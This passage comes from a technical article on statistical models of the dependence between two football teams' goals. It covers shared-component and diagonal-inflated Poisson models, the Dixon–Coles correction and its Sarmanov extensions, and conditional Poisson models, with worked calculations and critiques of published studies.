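| Bivariate Poisson with extra 1-1 draws | 43 | 58 | 9 | 2 |

The independent model predicted 29 too few draws, 25 of them at 1-1. The bivariate Poisson model reduced this shortfall by 16, but 11 of the draws it added were 0-0, which the independent model already predicted in the right number, and only two were 1-1.

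The estimated team strengths can't be compared directly between the two models. Milan's defensive parameter, where a lower value means a better defence, was −0.50 in the independent model and −0.92 in the bivariate one, where it acts only on λ2, the part of the visitors' goals that is not shared. An average team visiting Milan could expect almost the same number of goals in both models, 0.51 in the first and 0.22 + 0.26 = 0.48 in the second.

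Over half of those 0.48 goals come from the shared component. With a constant λ0, no team's expected goals can fall below λ0, however strong the opponent. Forecasters still mostly keep λ0 constant. Ley and colleagues do, and so does *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction*, in which team strengths change over time. *Estimating the change in soccer's home advantage during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020) uses one constant for each league.

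### Diagonal inflation

The last row of the table comes from an extension that adds probability directly to the draws, which lie on the diagonal of the score matrix. In this diagonal-inflated model, a match is a draw by decree with probability p, and its score comes from a separate distribution D over 0-0, 1-1, 2-2 and so on. Otherwise the score comes from the bivariate Poisson:

P(i, j) = (1 − p) × BP(i, j) if i and j differ

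P(i, i) = (1 − p) × BP(i, i) + p × D(i)

where BP is the bivariate Poisson probability. D can be a Poisson or geometric distribution, or simply a list of probabilities for the first few draws. If D puts everything on 0-0, the model is called zero-inflated.

The EM algorithm for this model also treats whether each drawn match came from D as a hidden quantity. Suppose p is 0.05 and D contains only 1-1. If the worked match with λ0 = 0.1 ends 1-1, the probability that the score came from D is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.118) = 0.31. The regressions then give this match a weight of 0.69. The new estimate of p is the average probability, over all matches, that the score came from D.

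For Serie A, Karlis and Ntzoufras tried several choices of D. Zero inflation and the geometric distribution gave no improvement. With free probabilities for 0-0 and 1-1, the fit put all the extra draws at 1-1, with p = 0.09 and λ0 = 0.23. The AIC fell from 1,603.9 to 1,591.1, and the BIC also favoured this version. *Estimating the change in soccer's home advantage during the Covid-19 pandemic* summarises their work as finding that football data did not warrant either team-specific covariances or diagonal inflation. That is right about the covariances, but the best of the twelve models they fitted to this season used diagonal inflation.

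It is unclear whether the model would have forecast the next season well. Karlis and Ntzoufras remark that 1-1 was a very popular score in Italy at the time. Petretta and colleagues' more recent data show almost no surplus of 1-1 draws, and the Bundesliga's extra draws were mainly goalless. If the inflated score is chosen from one season's data, the inflation term may well be fitting a temporary pattern, or chance.

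A constant p also applies the same inflation to every match, even those where a draw should be unlikely. If a strong team is expected to score 3 goals and its opponent 0.5, the probability of 1-1 under independence is 0.045. Inflation of 0.09 at 1-1 nearly triples this to 0.131.

The marginal distributions change too, and are no longer Poisson. If the two counts are otherwise independent and all the inflation is at 1-1, the covariance works out as

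Cov(X, Y) = p(1 − p)(λ − 1)(μ − 1)

where λ and μ are the means before inflation. This is negative whenever one mean is above 1 and the other below. Karlis and Ntzoufras give the example of p = 0.5 with means of 0.5 and 2, where the covariance is −0.125. So a model can have more draws than independence implies and a negative correlation at the same time, and a surplus of draws is not in itself evidence that the two teams' goals rise and fall together.

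### Is a shared component needed once the teams are known?

In the conference slides for *On the dependency of soccer scores*, Groll and colleagues object to how Dixon and Coles, whose adjustment is the best-known alternative, looked for dependence. Dixon and Coles compared the joint distribution of scores with the marginal distributions, and that comparison includes the effect of mixing strong and weak teams. Groll and colleagues' own test on three European Championships found no extra covariance, but its design has a weakness beyond the small number of matches.

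The two separate means were λ1 = g × r and λ2 = g/r. The general level g was estimated at 1.19 goals and was the same for every match, while the ratio r depended on the differences between the two teams in the 15 candidate variables. The product λ1λ2 is therefore always 1.42, so whatever raises one mean lowers the other, which makes them negatively correlated across matches. λ0 had its own formula, based on the sizes of the same 15 differences, so the shared component could be larger in even matches or in uneven ones.

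They fitted the model by boosting, which builds it up in many small steps. At each step, the procedure picks the variable that best reduces the remaining misfit and moves its coefficient by a tenth of the suggested amount. It does this for each formula in turn. They chose the number of steps by ten-fold cross-validation, fitting on nine tenths of the matches, checking on the rest, and repeating for each tenth. Variables that the procedure never picks stay out of the model. It picked none for λ0, whose constant term also stayed at its starting value.

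*Prediction of the FIFA World Cup 2018* (2018) later cited this result as "some evidence" that two independent Poisson distributions can be enough. But λ0 started at 0.0001, and because its formula is exponential, the size of each step is proportional to λ0. If the true value had been 0.1 in matches between equal teams, the constant term would have needed over a million steps of the algorithm, as described, to reach the matching value. The reported constant, −9.21, is just the logarithm of the starting value. The result could therefore have come from a true λ0 of either zero or 0.1.

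Groll and colleagues also mention an earlier model of European Championship matches, by Groll and Abedieh, that gave both teams in a match the same random effect. The estimated size of this effect was below 0.00001. This may be better evidence against a shared component, though such an effect, too, can capture only positive dependence.

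## Adjusting particular scorelines: Dixon–Coles and its extensions

A shared component changes every cell of the score matrix, including the high-scoring draws that seem to need no correction. Dixon and Coles (1997) had earlier proposed, in *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market*, keeping the independent Poisson model and correcting only the probabilities of 0-0, 1-0, 0-1 and 1-1. Forecasters still use the correction widely, and Petretta and colleagues describe the model as a point of reference.

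Dixon and Coles studied English league and cup matches from 1992 to 1995 and found independence a sensible assumption except at 0-0, 1-0, 0-1 and 1-1. There were more 0-0 and 1-1 draws than independence predicts. Groll and colleagues' objection to this comparison is weaker for 0-0, because mixing strong and weak teams usually makes that score look rarer. The true surplus of 0-0 draws within fixtures may therefore have been larger than the one Dixon and Coles saw.

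Betting on Dixon and Coles's forecasts at 1995–96 odds gave a positive return. But the forecasts also allowed for changes in the teams' form, so the profit is only weak evidence for adjusting the four scores.

### The four factors

The Dixon–Coles adjustment multiplies four of the independent model's probabilities by these factors:

0-0: 1 − λμρ

1-0: 1 + μρ

0-1: 1 + λρ

1-1: 1 − ρ

All other scores keep a factor of 1. When ρ = 0, the two teams' goals are independent. A negative ρ makes 0-0 and 1-1 more likely and 1-0 and 0-1 less likely, and a positive ρ does the reverse. The sign is easy to get wrong, because a negative ρ produces a positive correlation between the teams' goals.

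It may also look odd that the factor for a 1-0 home win contains the away team's mean. The reason becomes clear when each factor is multiplied by the probability it corrects. Under independence, the four scores have probabilities of e^(−(λ+μ)) times 1, λ, μ and λμ, in the order listed above. Each of the four changes therefore has the same size:

|ρ| × λμ × e^(−(λ+μ))

In the worked match, with λ = 1.6, μ = 1.2 and ρ = −0.1, this is 0.0117.

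| Score | Independent | Factor | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-0 | 0.0608 | 1.192 | 0.0725 |
| 1-0 | 0.0973 | 0.880 | 0.0856 |
| 0-1 | 0.0730 | 0.840 | 0.0613 |
| 1-1 | 0.1168 | 1.100 | 0.1284 |

The probability of a draw rises by twice this amount, from 0.247 to 0.270. The probability of a home win falls from 0.467 to 0.455, and that of an away win from 0.286 to 0.275.

Because the changes are equal in size, each team's marginal distribution of goals also stays Poisson with the same mean. In the row for X = 0, the cell 0-0 gains what 0-1 loses, and in the row for X = 1, 1-1 gains what 1-0 loses. The two columns balance in the same way, and no other cell changes. The matrix therefore still adds up to one, and forecasters need to rescale it only because they cut off the highest scores.

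This gives a quick test of a computer program, and some informal versions fail it. *Dixon–Coles Correction*, a page on a sports-modelling website, lists the factors as 1 − ρ for 0-0, 1-0 and 0-1, and 1 + ρ for 1-1. In the worked match with ρ = −0.1, those factors make 1-0 and 0-1 more likely and 1-1 less likely. The changes don't cancel, and after rescaling the probability of a draw is 0.239 instead of 0.270, although the page describes its correction as raising it.

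No probability can be negative, so every factor must be at least zero. This limits ρ to the range

max(−1/λ, −1/μ) ≤ ρ ≤ min(1/(λμ), 1)

which is −0.625 to 0.521 in the worked match. Forecasters usually estimate one ρ for a whole competition, so it has to respect the limits in every fixture. In practice this is rarely a problem. A ρ of −0.1, for example, breaks them only if some team is expected to score more than ten goals.

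The adjustment also adds only one parameter and hardly changes simulation. A program can draw the two teams' goals independently and, only if the score is one of the four, draw again among those four with the adjusted probabilities. In the worked match, the second draw is needed 35% of the time.

### Which surpluses of draws it fits

Heuer and colleagues found a pattern in Bundesliga scores that the adjustment fits better than a shared component does. In the worked match, a ρ of −0.104 makes 0-0 20% more likely and 1-1 10% more likely, while 1-0 becomes about 12% less likely and 0-1 about 17% less likely. The probability of 3-3 stays the same. These results roughly match the German data.

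The Dixon–Coles adjustment would have done badly in the 1991–92 Serie A season, when the independent model predicted the right number of goalless draws but 25 too few 1-1 draws. The adjustment changes the probabilities of these two scores by the same amount, so it can't add a 1-1 draw to its predictions without also adding a goalless one.

The size of the adjustment also varies sensibly between matches. For a given ρ, it is proportional to λμe^(−(λ+μ)), which is largest when each team is expected to score one goal and smaller in one-sided or high-scoring fixtures. If the teams are expected to score 3 and 0.5 goals, a ρ of −0.1 raises the probability of 1-1 from 0.045 to 0.050. The diagonal inflation that Karlis and Ntzoufras estimated for Serie A would nearly triple that probability.

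### What it cannot change

All four corrected scores have fewer than three goals, and their combined probability stays the same. With λ and μ fixed, ρ therefore cannot change the probability of more than 2.5 goals, which remains 0.531 in the worked match. With ρ = −0.1, the probabilities of no goals and of exactly two goals each rise by 0.0117, and the probability of exactly one goal falls by 0.0234. The probability that both teams score rises from 0.558 to 0.569. If a forecaster estimates ρ together with the team strengths, λ and μ may shift slightly, which can change the probability of more than 2.5 goals.

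The effect on correlation is also tiny. Only 1-1 contributes to the change in the average of XY, so the covariance is −ρλμe^(−(λ+μ)), or 0.0117 here, and the correlation is

−ρ × √(λμ) × e^(−(λ+μ))

With ρ = −0.1, the Dixon–Coles adjustment gives a correlation of about 0.008 between the two teams' goals in the worked match. A shared component that raised the draw probability by only half as much gave a correlation of 0.07. Over the full permitted range of ρ, the adjustment can only produce correlations between −0.044 and 0.053 in this match.

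As Petretta and colleagues point out, the adjustment also cannot make a team's chance of scoring two or more goals depend on how many the opponent scores. In the worked match with ρ = −0.1, the away team's goals depend on the home team's as follows.

| Home goals | Away 0 | Away 1 | Away 2 or more | Expected away goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.359 | 0.304 | 0.337 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.265 | 0.398 | 0.337 | 1.24 |
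| 2 or more | 0.301 | 0.361 | 0.337 | 1.20 |

The away team's expected goals rise when the home team scores once, then fall back to the original 1.2 if the home team scores again. It is hard to see why football would work like this. The model describes a surplus of particular scores and doesn't explain how one team's goals influence the other's.

Petretta and colleagues found that the negative correlation in raw results extends beyond the four low scores. This does not refute the Dixon–Coles model, because mixing strong and weak teams would produce such a correlation even if the model were exactly right for every match.

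### Estimates of ρ

Shelopugin and Sirotkin estimated ρ at −0.060 for football around the world. They trained their machine-learning model to predict λ and μ, then chose ρ using 90,979 matches held out from training. In the worked match, this ρ would raise the probability of a draw from 0.247 to 0.261.

In 311,166 later club matches, the adjustment lowered the log loss of the forecasts of home win, draw and away win from 0.58390 to 0.58364. Log loss is an average penalty, so lower is better. But in the 9,481 international matches among them, it rose slightly, from 0.5635 to 0.5639. The difference may be due to chance, or a ρ suited to domestic leagues could have the wrong sign for some competitions.

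The Champions League may have fewer draws than an independent model predicts. In 2024–25, the first season of its new format, only 18 of the 144 league-phase matches were draws, while an independent model fitted to domestic leagues predicted 31. *Predicting Qualification Thresholds in the UEFA Champions League and Europa League* suggests that the format gives teams more reason to play for a win. A Dixon–Coles model fitted to that Champions League season gave ρ = 0.102, which makes 0-0 22% less likely and 1-1 10% less likely in a match between equal teams, but it still predicted an average of 26 draws.

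A further simulation varied ρ and held everything else constant. The average number of draws fell almost linearly, from 30.1 at ρ = 0 to 27.4 at 0.1 and 24.7 at 0.2. Even at 0.2, which is twice the estimate, the average was far above 18. The adjustment can lower the number of draws only a little, because it changes the probabilities of just two drawn scores, and by small amounts.

The evidence for a positive ρ is weak. The estimate of 0.102 had a standard error of 0.096, and adding the following season, which had 25 draws, lowered the estimate to 0.036. For the Europa League, adding the second season raised the estimate from 0.005 to 0.064.

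This uncertainty is unavoidable with so few matches. For fixtures like the worked match, and a true ρ near zero, the standard error from n matches is about 1.22/√n, which is 0.10 for the 144 matches of one Champions League season and 0.06 for the 380 of a Premier League season. It would take almost 1,700 matches for a true ρ of −0.06 to be two standard errors from zero. A forecaster with one season of data would probably do better to use a ρ estimated from a larger set of similar competitions than to estimate it from that season alone.

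### Reaching more scores: the Sarmanov family

Michels, Ötting and Karlis (2023), in *Extending the Dixon and Coles model*, showed that the adjustment belongs to a much larger family of joint distributions, which Sarmanov introduced in 1966. They all have the form

P(X = i, Y = j) = P(X = i) × P(Y = j) × [1 + ω q₁(i) q₂(j)]

where ω sets the strength of the dependence, and q₁ and q₂ are functions that decide which scores it affects. Each function must average zero over its team's marginal distribution:

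Σ q₁(i) P(X = i) = 0, and likewise for q₂

This condition preserves the marginals. When a row of the matrix is summed, the extra term is proportional to the average of q₂, which is zero, so the row adds up to P(X = i). The bracket must also never be negative, which limits ω.

Dixon–Coles corresponds to q₁(0) = −λ, q₁(1) = 1 and q₁ = 0 for two or more goals, with μ in place of λ for the away team. The adjustment therefore does not change scorelines in which either team scores more than once. The parameter ω equals −ρ, so a positive ω makes 0-0 and 1-1 more likely.

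Michels and colleagues also try multiplying both functions by the team's mean. In a single match this is equivalent to changing ρ, but across matches it makes the adjustment stronger where the teams are expected to score more.

Another version reaches two goals, with q₁(0) = −λ², q₁(1) = −λ, q₁(2) = 4 and zero after that. In the worked match, an ω of −0.02 changes nine cells by these amounts:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Y = 2 |
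|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | −0.0045 | −0.0045 | +0.0090 |
| X = 1 | −0.0045 | −0.0045 | +0.0090 |
| X = 2 | +0.0090 | +0.0090 | −0.0179 |

The four low scores and 2-2 lose probability, while 2-0, 0-2, 2-1 and 1-2 gain it. The probability of more than 2.5 goals still does not change, because 2-0 and 0-2 together gain the 0.018 that the four low scores lose. The probability of more than 3.5 goals falls, because 2-2 counts towards it but 2-1 and 1-2 do not.

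One can adjust the probability of every score by using q₁(i) = e^(−i) − a, where a is the average of e^(−X). Others had studied this version before. The function is positive when a team fails to score and becomes negative as its goals increase. In the worked match, an ω of −1 makes 0-0 34% less likely, 3-0 17% more likely and 0-3 27% more likely, and barely changes the probability of 1-1. The correlation is then −0.09, and a more negative ω could lower it to −0.28, far beyond the Dixon–Coles limit of −0.044.

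The Sarmanov form works with any marginal distributions, including the negative binomial, which allows for overdispersion. The negative binomial has variance m + m²/φ, where m is the mean, so a smaller φ gives a larger variance. When the adjustment is restricted to the four low scores, q(0) is minus the ratio of the probability of one goal to the probability of none. For a Poisson distribution this ratio is the mean, so the adjustment reduces to that of Dixon–Coles.

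Michels and colleagues' preferred version, the Alternative Negative binomial Sarmanov (ANS) model, replaces 1/e with φ/(φ + m) in the function that covers every score. How quickly the adjustment changes from one goal to the next then depends on the mean and the overdispersion. This adds no parameters, since φ and m are already in the marginal distributions.

### Women's football

Michels and colleagues built these models for women's football, where the pattern of scores is quite different. Their data cover nine seasons (2011–12 to 2018–19, and 2021–22) of the top women's leagues in England, Germany, France and Spain. They calculated the same ratios as Petretta and colleagues did for men, and a ratio of 100 again means independence.

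| Score | England | Germany | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-0 | 74 | 46 | 44 | 66 |
| 1-0 | 105 | 83 | 73 | 85 |
| 0-1 | 82 | 84 | 91 | 87 |
| 1-1 | 95 | 110 | 115 | 100 |
| 3-0 | 119 | 142 | 148 | 123 |
| 0-3 | 90 | 176 | 168 | 143 |
| 4-0 | 167 | 153 | 154 | 159 |
| 0-4 | 182 | 219 | 194 | 206 |

The correlation between home and away goals was −0.27 in England, −0.35 in Germany, −0.40 in France and −0.26 in Spain. A 4-0 win for either side was much more common in all four leagues than independence predicts. Goalless draws in Germany were less than half as common as predicted, with a standard error of 6 percentage points.

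A Dixon–Coles model with team strengths can reproduce a strongly negative correlation between the two teams' goals across matches if a few clubs are far stronger than the rest. The adjustment cannot produce such a correlation within a single match. Michels and colleagues calculate that the lowest correlation it allows in their data is −0.05, and they consider this a serious weakness of the model. Comparing this limit with the observed correlations is misleading, however, because the observed correlations are measured across matches.

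Their model comparison supports this interpretation. They fitted each model twice, first with the same expected goals in every match of a league, then with attack and defence strengths for each team. The table shows how much each kind of dependence improves the AIC over an independent model with the same type of marginal distribution. A negative number means the dependence made the AIC worse.

| AIC improvement | England | Germany | France | Spain |
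|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS, no team strengths | 47.2 | 173.6 | 208.3 | 166.0 |
| ANS, with team strengths | −0.5 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Dixon–Coles, with team strengths | −1.8 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −1.6 |

Including team strengths in the model removes nearly all the apparent benefit of modelling dependence. In France, an improvement of 208 shrinks to 2. Germany is the only league where the remaining dependence is convincing, and even there it is far smaller than it appears in the raw scores. The standard Dixon–Coles adjustment has practically no effect in any of the leagues. Its extra parameter adds 2 points to the AIC, and the better fit offsets less than half a point of that.

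Overdispersion also shrinks when the model includes team strengths. For the German data, replacing independent Poisson distributions with negative binomial ones improves the AIC by 536 without team strengths but by only 15 with them. For the English data, the negative binomial version is slightly worse when the model includes team strengths.

For England, the Poisson model whose adjustment extends to two goals had the best AIC, 2.1 lower than that of the independent Poisson model. Michels and colleagues tried several variants, so such a small advantage for the best one could easily be chance.

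They also added up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual frequencies of all scores. For Germany, the total was 14.0 percentage points with the independent Poisson model and 13.2 with the ANS model. For France, it fell from 13.7 to 13.3, and for Spain, the ANS model was no better than the independent one. Michels and colleagues fitted the models to these same matches, so the figures measure fit and not forecasting ability.

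Michels and colleagues ran only one forecasting test, on the German season of 2021–22. They fitted the ANS model to the first 15 rounds and ran 1,000 simulations of the other seven. The 95% intervals for the final points included every team's actual total. With only 12 teams, that would happen more than half the time even if each interval had exactly a 95% chance of containing the total. They did not run the same test with an independent model. It might have done just as well, because a team's points over seven matches depend much more on its strength than on the link between the two scores.

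In men's football, Lazarou applied negative binomial Sarmanov models to the English, Spanish, German and Dutch leagues. These models performed about as well as the Poisson versions overall, and better in some leagues.

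## One team's goals given the other's: the conditional Poisson model

Forecasters can also build the score matrix one row at a time. They assign a probability to each number of home goals, then a distribution of away goals given that number. Any joint distribution can be factorised this way, so the modelling consists of choosing how the distribution of away goals depends on the number of home goals.

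Berkhout and Plug (2004), in *A bivariate Poisson count data model using conditional probabilities*, made both distributions Poisson. Econometricians mostly relied on the shared-component model at the time, and Berkhout and Plug objected that it rules out negative correlation. They tried their alternative on simulated data and on data about recreation. In football terms, it is

X is Poisson with mean λ

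Y given X = x is Poisson with mean m × e^(φx)

where m is the number of goals that the away team can expect if the home team fails to score. Each home goal multiplies this number by e^φ. If φ is −0.1, each one takes away about 10%. If φ is zero, the two teams' goals are independent.

The model links final totals and ignores the order of the goals. A home goal in the last minute lowers the away team's expected goals for the whole match as much as one in the first minute, so φ does not directly measure how teams react to conceding.

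In the original version, team strengths and other information go into log m, and φ is the coefficient of the home team's goals, an extra explanatory variable. Batsindila Nganga, Bidounga and Mizère (2019), in *The covariance structure of the bivariate weighted Poisson distribution*, show that the maximum likelihood estimates then come from two separate regressions. For football, these are ordinary Poisson regressions, one for home goals and one for away goals, with home goals as a predictor in the second. Any statistics package can fit them without the EM algorithm.

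### Mean, covariance and variance

The drawback of the original version is that m is not the away team's expected number of goals. To find that, one has to average e^(φX) over the possible home scores:

Σ e^(φx) × e^(−λ) λ^x / x! = e^(−λ) × Σ (λe^φ)^x / x! = e^(λ(e^φ − 1))

The last step uses the fact that the second sum is the series for e raised to the power λe^φ. The away team's mean is m times this result, so it equals μ if

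m = μ × e^(−λ(e^φ − 1))

Piancastelli, Barreto-Souza and Ombao (2020) introduced this mean-based form in *Flexible Bivariate INGARCH Process With a Broad Range of Contemporaneous Correlation* to model monthly counts of hepatitis cases in two Brazilian cities. With this form, a forecaster can estimate λ and μ in the usual way and then add dependence without changing either.

The two forms behave differently when the opponent changes. Suppose φ is −0.1 and m is 1.40, so the away mean is 1.20 against a home team expected to score 1.6 goals. If a stronger home team is expected to score 3 and m stays the same, the away mean falls to 1.05. In the mean-based form, the away mean stays at 1.20 and m rises to 1.60. However, the mean-based form also puts λ in the away team's rate, so in general the two regressions can no longer be fitted separately.

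For the covariance, the same kind of sum gives the average of X × e^(φX) as λe^φ × e^(λ(e^φ − 1)). Multiplying by m gives E(XY) = λμe^φ. Subtracting λμ leaves

Cov(X, Y) = λμ(e^φ − 1)

The variance of Y needs a little more work. Write R for the away team's rate, m × e^(φX), which varies with the home score. Given X, the away goals are Poisson, so their variance is R. The total variance is the average of R plus the variance of R. The average of R is μ. The average of R² is m² × e^(λ(e^(2φ) − 1)), and putting in the value of m turns this into μ² × e^(λ(e^φ − 1)²). Therefore

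Var(Y) = μ + μ² × [e^(λ(e^φ − 1)²) − 1]

The square makes the bracket positive for any φ other than zero. The away goals are overdispersed whether the dependence is positive or negative, while the home goals remain exactly Poisson. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

(e^φ − 1) × √(λμ / (1 + μ[e^(λ(e^φ − 1)²) − 1]))

The literature contains several versions of the variance, so anyone who programs the model should check it. Piancastelli and colleagues give the version above, as does *Comparison between two bivariate Poisson distributions through the phi-divergence* (Batsindila Nganga, Bidounga and colleagues, 2017). In an example, Batsindila Nganga and colleagues (2019) omit the square and conclude that a negative φ makes the second count less variable than a Poisson count, but their proof keeps the square and implies the opposite.

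In their study of the Premier League, Nolan and colleagues give the variance as μ + λμ(e^φ − 1)², which contradicts their correct formula for the correlation. Even as an approximation for weak dependence, the second term lacks a factor of μ. With the means of the worked match and φ = −0.1, the error is harmless, since the printed formula gives a variance of 1.217 instead of 1.221. With φ = −1, it would give 1.97 instead of 2.49.

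φ can take any value, unlike ρ in the Dixon–Coles adjustment, but the correlation has limits. As φ moves away from zero, the variance of Y eventually grows faster than the covariance. In the worked match the correlation can go no further than about ±0.63, which it reaches at φ = −1.45 and φ = 0.57. Beyond those points it weakens again. This is the only sense in which a φ closer to zero means stronger dependence, as Nolan and colleagues put it, and it has no bearing on football. At φ = −1.45 the away team would expect 4.1 goals if the home team failed to score and 0.96 if it scored once.

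### The worked match with φ = −0.1

With λ = 1.6, μ = 1.2 and φ = −0.1, the value of m is 1.2 × e^(0.152) = 1.40. The away team expects 1.40 goals if the home team scores none, 1.26 if it scores one, 1.14 if it scores two and 1.04 if it scores three. The probability of 0-0 is the probability of no home goals times the probability of no away goals at a rate of 1.40:

P(0-0) = 0.2019 × e^(−1.397) = 0.050

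For 1-1, the away rate is 1.26:

P(1-1) = 0.3230 × 1.264 × e^(−1.264) = 0.115

| | Independent | φ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0-0 | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| 1-0 | 0.097 | 0.091 |
| 0-1 | 0.073 | 0.070 |
| 1-1 | 0.117 | 0.115 |
| 2-0 | 0.078 | 0.082 |
| 0-2 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| 2-2 | 0.056 | 0.054 |
| 3-0 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| 0-3 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 3-3 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Home win | 0.467 | 0.472 |
| Draw | 0.247 | 0.229 |
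| Away win | 0.286 | 0.300 |

The covariance is −0.18 and the correlation is −0.13, about three times the most negative value the Dixon–Coles adjustment can reach in this match. Probability moves from draws to clear wins. A 3-0 win becomes 18% more likely and a 0-3 defeat 30% more likely.

The probability of more than 2.5 total goals also changes, rising from 0.531 to 0.543, while that of more than 3.5 falls slightly, from 0.308 to 0.304, because negative covariance reduces the variance of the total. The Dixon–Coles adjustment leaves both probabilities unchanged.

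A goalless draw becomes 18% less likely, but the Bundesliga has a surplus of goalless draws. The single parameter φ cannot produce both this surplus and a negative correlation, because changing it moves the probability of 0-0 and the correlation in the same direction. A forecaster who thinks both are real needs another parameter or a different model.

With a small positive φ, the model is almost the same as one with a shared component. In the worked match, φ = 0.051 gives the same covariance as λ0 = 0.1 did. The away team's expected goals are then 1.10, 1.22 and 1.35 after zero, two and four home goals, nearly the same as with the shared component, and the probability of a draw is 0.257 instead of 0.258. The two models differ more when the dependence is stronger, because each home goal multiplies the away team's expected goals by a constant factor in the conditional model but adds a constant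 amount in the shared-component model.

Batsindila Nganga and colleagues (2017) argue that the conditional and shared-component models are asymptotically equal. Their proof lets the mean of the shared component shrink to zero, but at that limit the shared-component model becomes the independent model, which matches the conditional model only if φ is zero.

### Forecasting when the home score is unknown

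Before kick-off nobody knows X, so the forecaster has to consider every value it might take. The probability that the away team scores j goals is

P(Y = j) = Σ P(X = i) × P(Y = j given X = i)

with the sum over all i. In the worked match this gives the away team a probability of 0.304 of failing to score, compared with 0.301 in the independent model. For the exact score no sum is needed, because each cell of the matrix is one of the products.

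A tempting shortcut is to put the home team's expected goals into the formula in place of its actual goals. The away team's rate would then be 1.397 × e^(−0.16) = 1.19, a little below the correct 1.20. The shortcut always gives too low a value, by the factor

e^(−λ(e^φ − 1 − φ))

which is roughly 1 − λφ²/2 when φ is small. The error is therefore proportional to the home team's expected goals and to the square of φ. For λ = 3 and φ = −0.3, the away mean would be 12% too low.

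The shortcut distorts the score matrix more than the mean. Using a single away rate of 1.19 for every home score ignores the estimated φ and makes the two teams' goals independent again, so the probability of a draw goes back from 0.229 to 0.247.

The opposite mistake is to enter the home team's actual score as if it were known. This is easy to do when testing a model on past matches, because the column of home goals is in the data file and is an input to the regression for away goals. The resulting probabilities for away goals will look better than any real forecast could. A fair test evaluates the whole matrix of scoreline probabilities, or sums over the home goals first.

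Simulating a match takes two draws, as in the independent model. The program draws X with mean λ, computes the away rate for that X, and draws Y using that rate. Simulating many matches covers the different values of X in proportion to their probabilities, so the program doesn't need to sum over them explicitly.

### Three seasons of the Premier League

Nolan and colleagues fitted the mean-based form to 1,140 Premier League matches from 2018–19, 2020–21 and 2023–24. They chose the middle season because most of its matches took place behind closed doors. In their model, the log of each team's expected goals depends on the log of the attendance (plus one, to allow for empty stadiums) and on the number of fouls the team suffered.

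With home goals first, they estimate φ at −0.107, with a 95% interval from −0.147 to −0.066. At the average means of these seasons, about 1.57 and 1.36 goals, this implies a correlation of −0.15, stronger than the −0.085 that Petretta and colleagues measured over five leagues.

The estimates are Bayesian, so they combine the data with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value was beforehand. Nolan and colleagues describe the prior for each parameter as a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate. A prior that narrow would carry about as much weight as all the matches together, pulling φ roughly halfway to zero and cutting its uncertainty to about 0.015. The reported uncertainty is 0.020, close to the 0.021 expected from 1,140 matches with almost no influence from the prior. The fit probably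 used a wider prior than the one described, and Nolan and colleagues say that other choices of prior gave similar results.

Fouls also limit the model's use in forecasting, because nobody knows their number until the match is over. A forecaster would have to predict the fouls first or leave them out. Leaving them out might reduce accuracy only slightly, since the 95% intervals for both foul effects include zero.

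Nolan and colleagues compared the models by leave-one-out cross-validation, which adds up the log of the probability that a model gives to each match's score when fitted to all the other matches. The total was −3552.1 for the conditional model with home goals first, −3552.0 with away goals first and −3565.0 for the independent model. The conditional models' totals were about 13 higher, which means they gave the actual score about 1.1% more probability in a typical match.

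They give no standard error for this gain. The usual one is the standard deviation of the match-by-match differences between two models' log scores, multiplied by the square root of the number of matches (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020, *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*). According to the *loo glossary*, which documents the software that Nolan and colleagues used, it tends to be smaller than the standard error of either model's total because some matches are hard to predict for every model. For a φ of this size it should be about |φ| × √(nλμ), or 5.3 here, which makes the gain about two and a half standard errors.

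That would normally be fairly good evidence, but Sivula and colleagues warn that the standard error is often too small, and is least reliable when the models make similar predictions, are misspecified or have little data. A blog post about their research, *more limitations of cross validation and actionable recommendations* (2020), suggests trusting the standard error if the difference exceeds 4, there are more than about 100 observations and the models are well specified. The Premier League comparison easily meets the first two conditions but not the third, because neither model includes the teams' strengths.

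### How much of φ comes from unequal teams

Attendance and fouls barely distinguish strong clubs from weak ones. With the estimated coefficient of 0.024, raising the crowd from 11,000 to 74,000 adds less than 5% to the home team's expected goals and nothing to the away team's. Five more fouls by the visitors add about 6%. The model therefore gives the champions and a relegated club nearly the same expected goals at home, and φ has to account for most of the difference between them.

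Such differences alone can make φ negative, by the law of total covariance. Suppose that half the fixtures in a league have mean goals of 2.11 and 0.90 and the other half 1.03 and 1.82, with independent goals in each fixture. The averages are 1.57 and 1.36, as in the real data. A conditional model without team strengths, fitted to a very large number of these matches, would give φ = −0.105. The spread between the fixtures is wide but does not seem absurd for the Premier League.

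The same invented league would also pass the other checks that Nolan and colleagues made, in which they compared seasons simulated from each fitted model with the real ones. Their independent model failed to reproduce the negative correlation and did worse than the conditional models on the share of home defeats, but it too lacks team strengths. In the invented league, 21% of matches are draws, compared with 24% if every match had the average means. The real data contain about 240 draws in 1,140 matches, also 21%. An independent model with team strengths might therefore have reproduced both the correlation and the results.

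Petretta and colleagues did include team strengths in their Mar-Co model, which averages the two orders. Their dependence parameter for England is −0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.038 to 0.015. It multiplies a transformed version of the opponent's score, so it isn't directly comparable to φ. In the worked match, it corresponds to about 2% fewer expected away goals for each home goal, with an interval from about 5% fewer to 2% more. The 10% that Nolan and colleagues found is well outside that interval. Two of the three seasons Nolan and colleagues used fall after the period Petretta and colleagues studied, so the league could have changed, but unequal teams are a much simpler explanation.

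Nolan and colleagues propose adding attack and defence strengths in future research. If the φ that remains after adding them is small, three seasons will not be enough to measure it. For fixtures like the worked match and a φ near zero, the standard error is about 1/√(nλμ), which is 0.037 for a season of 380 matches. Putting a true φ of −0.02 two standard errors from zero would take about 5,200 matches, or nearly 14 seasons.

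### Why the scores do not favour home goals first

The two orders had almost the same joint score, so Nolan and colleagues compared them on the second step alone. The score for that step was −1721.8 for away goals given home goals and −1817.2 for home goals given away goals. They took the higher figure as support for putting home goals first, but warned that it does not show that home goals cause away goals.

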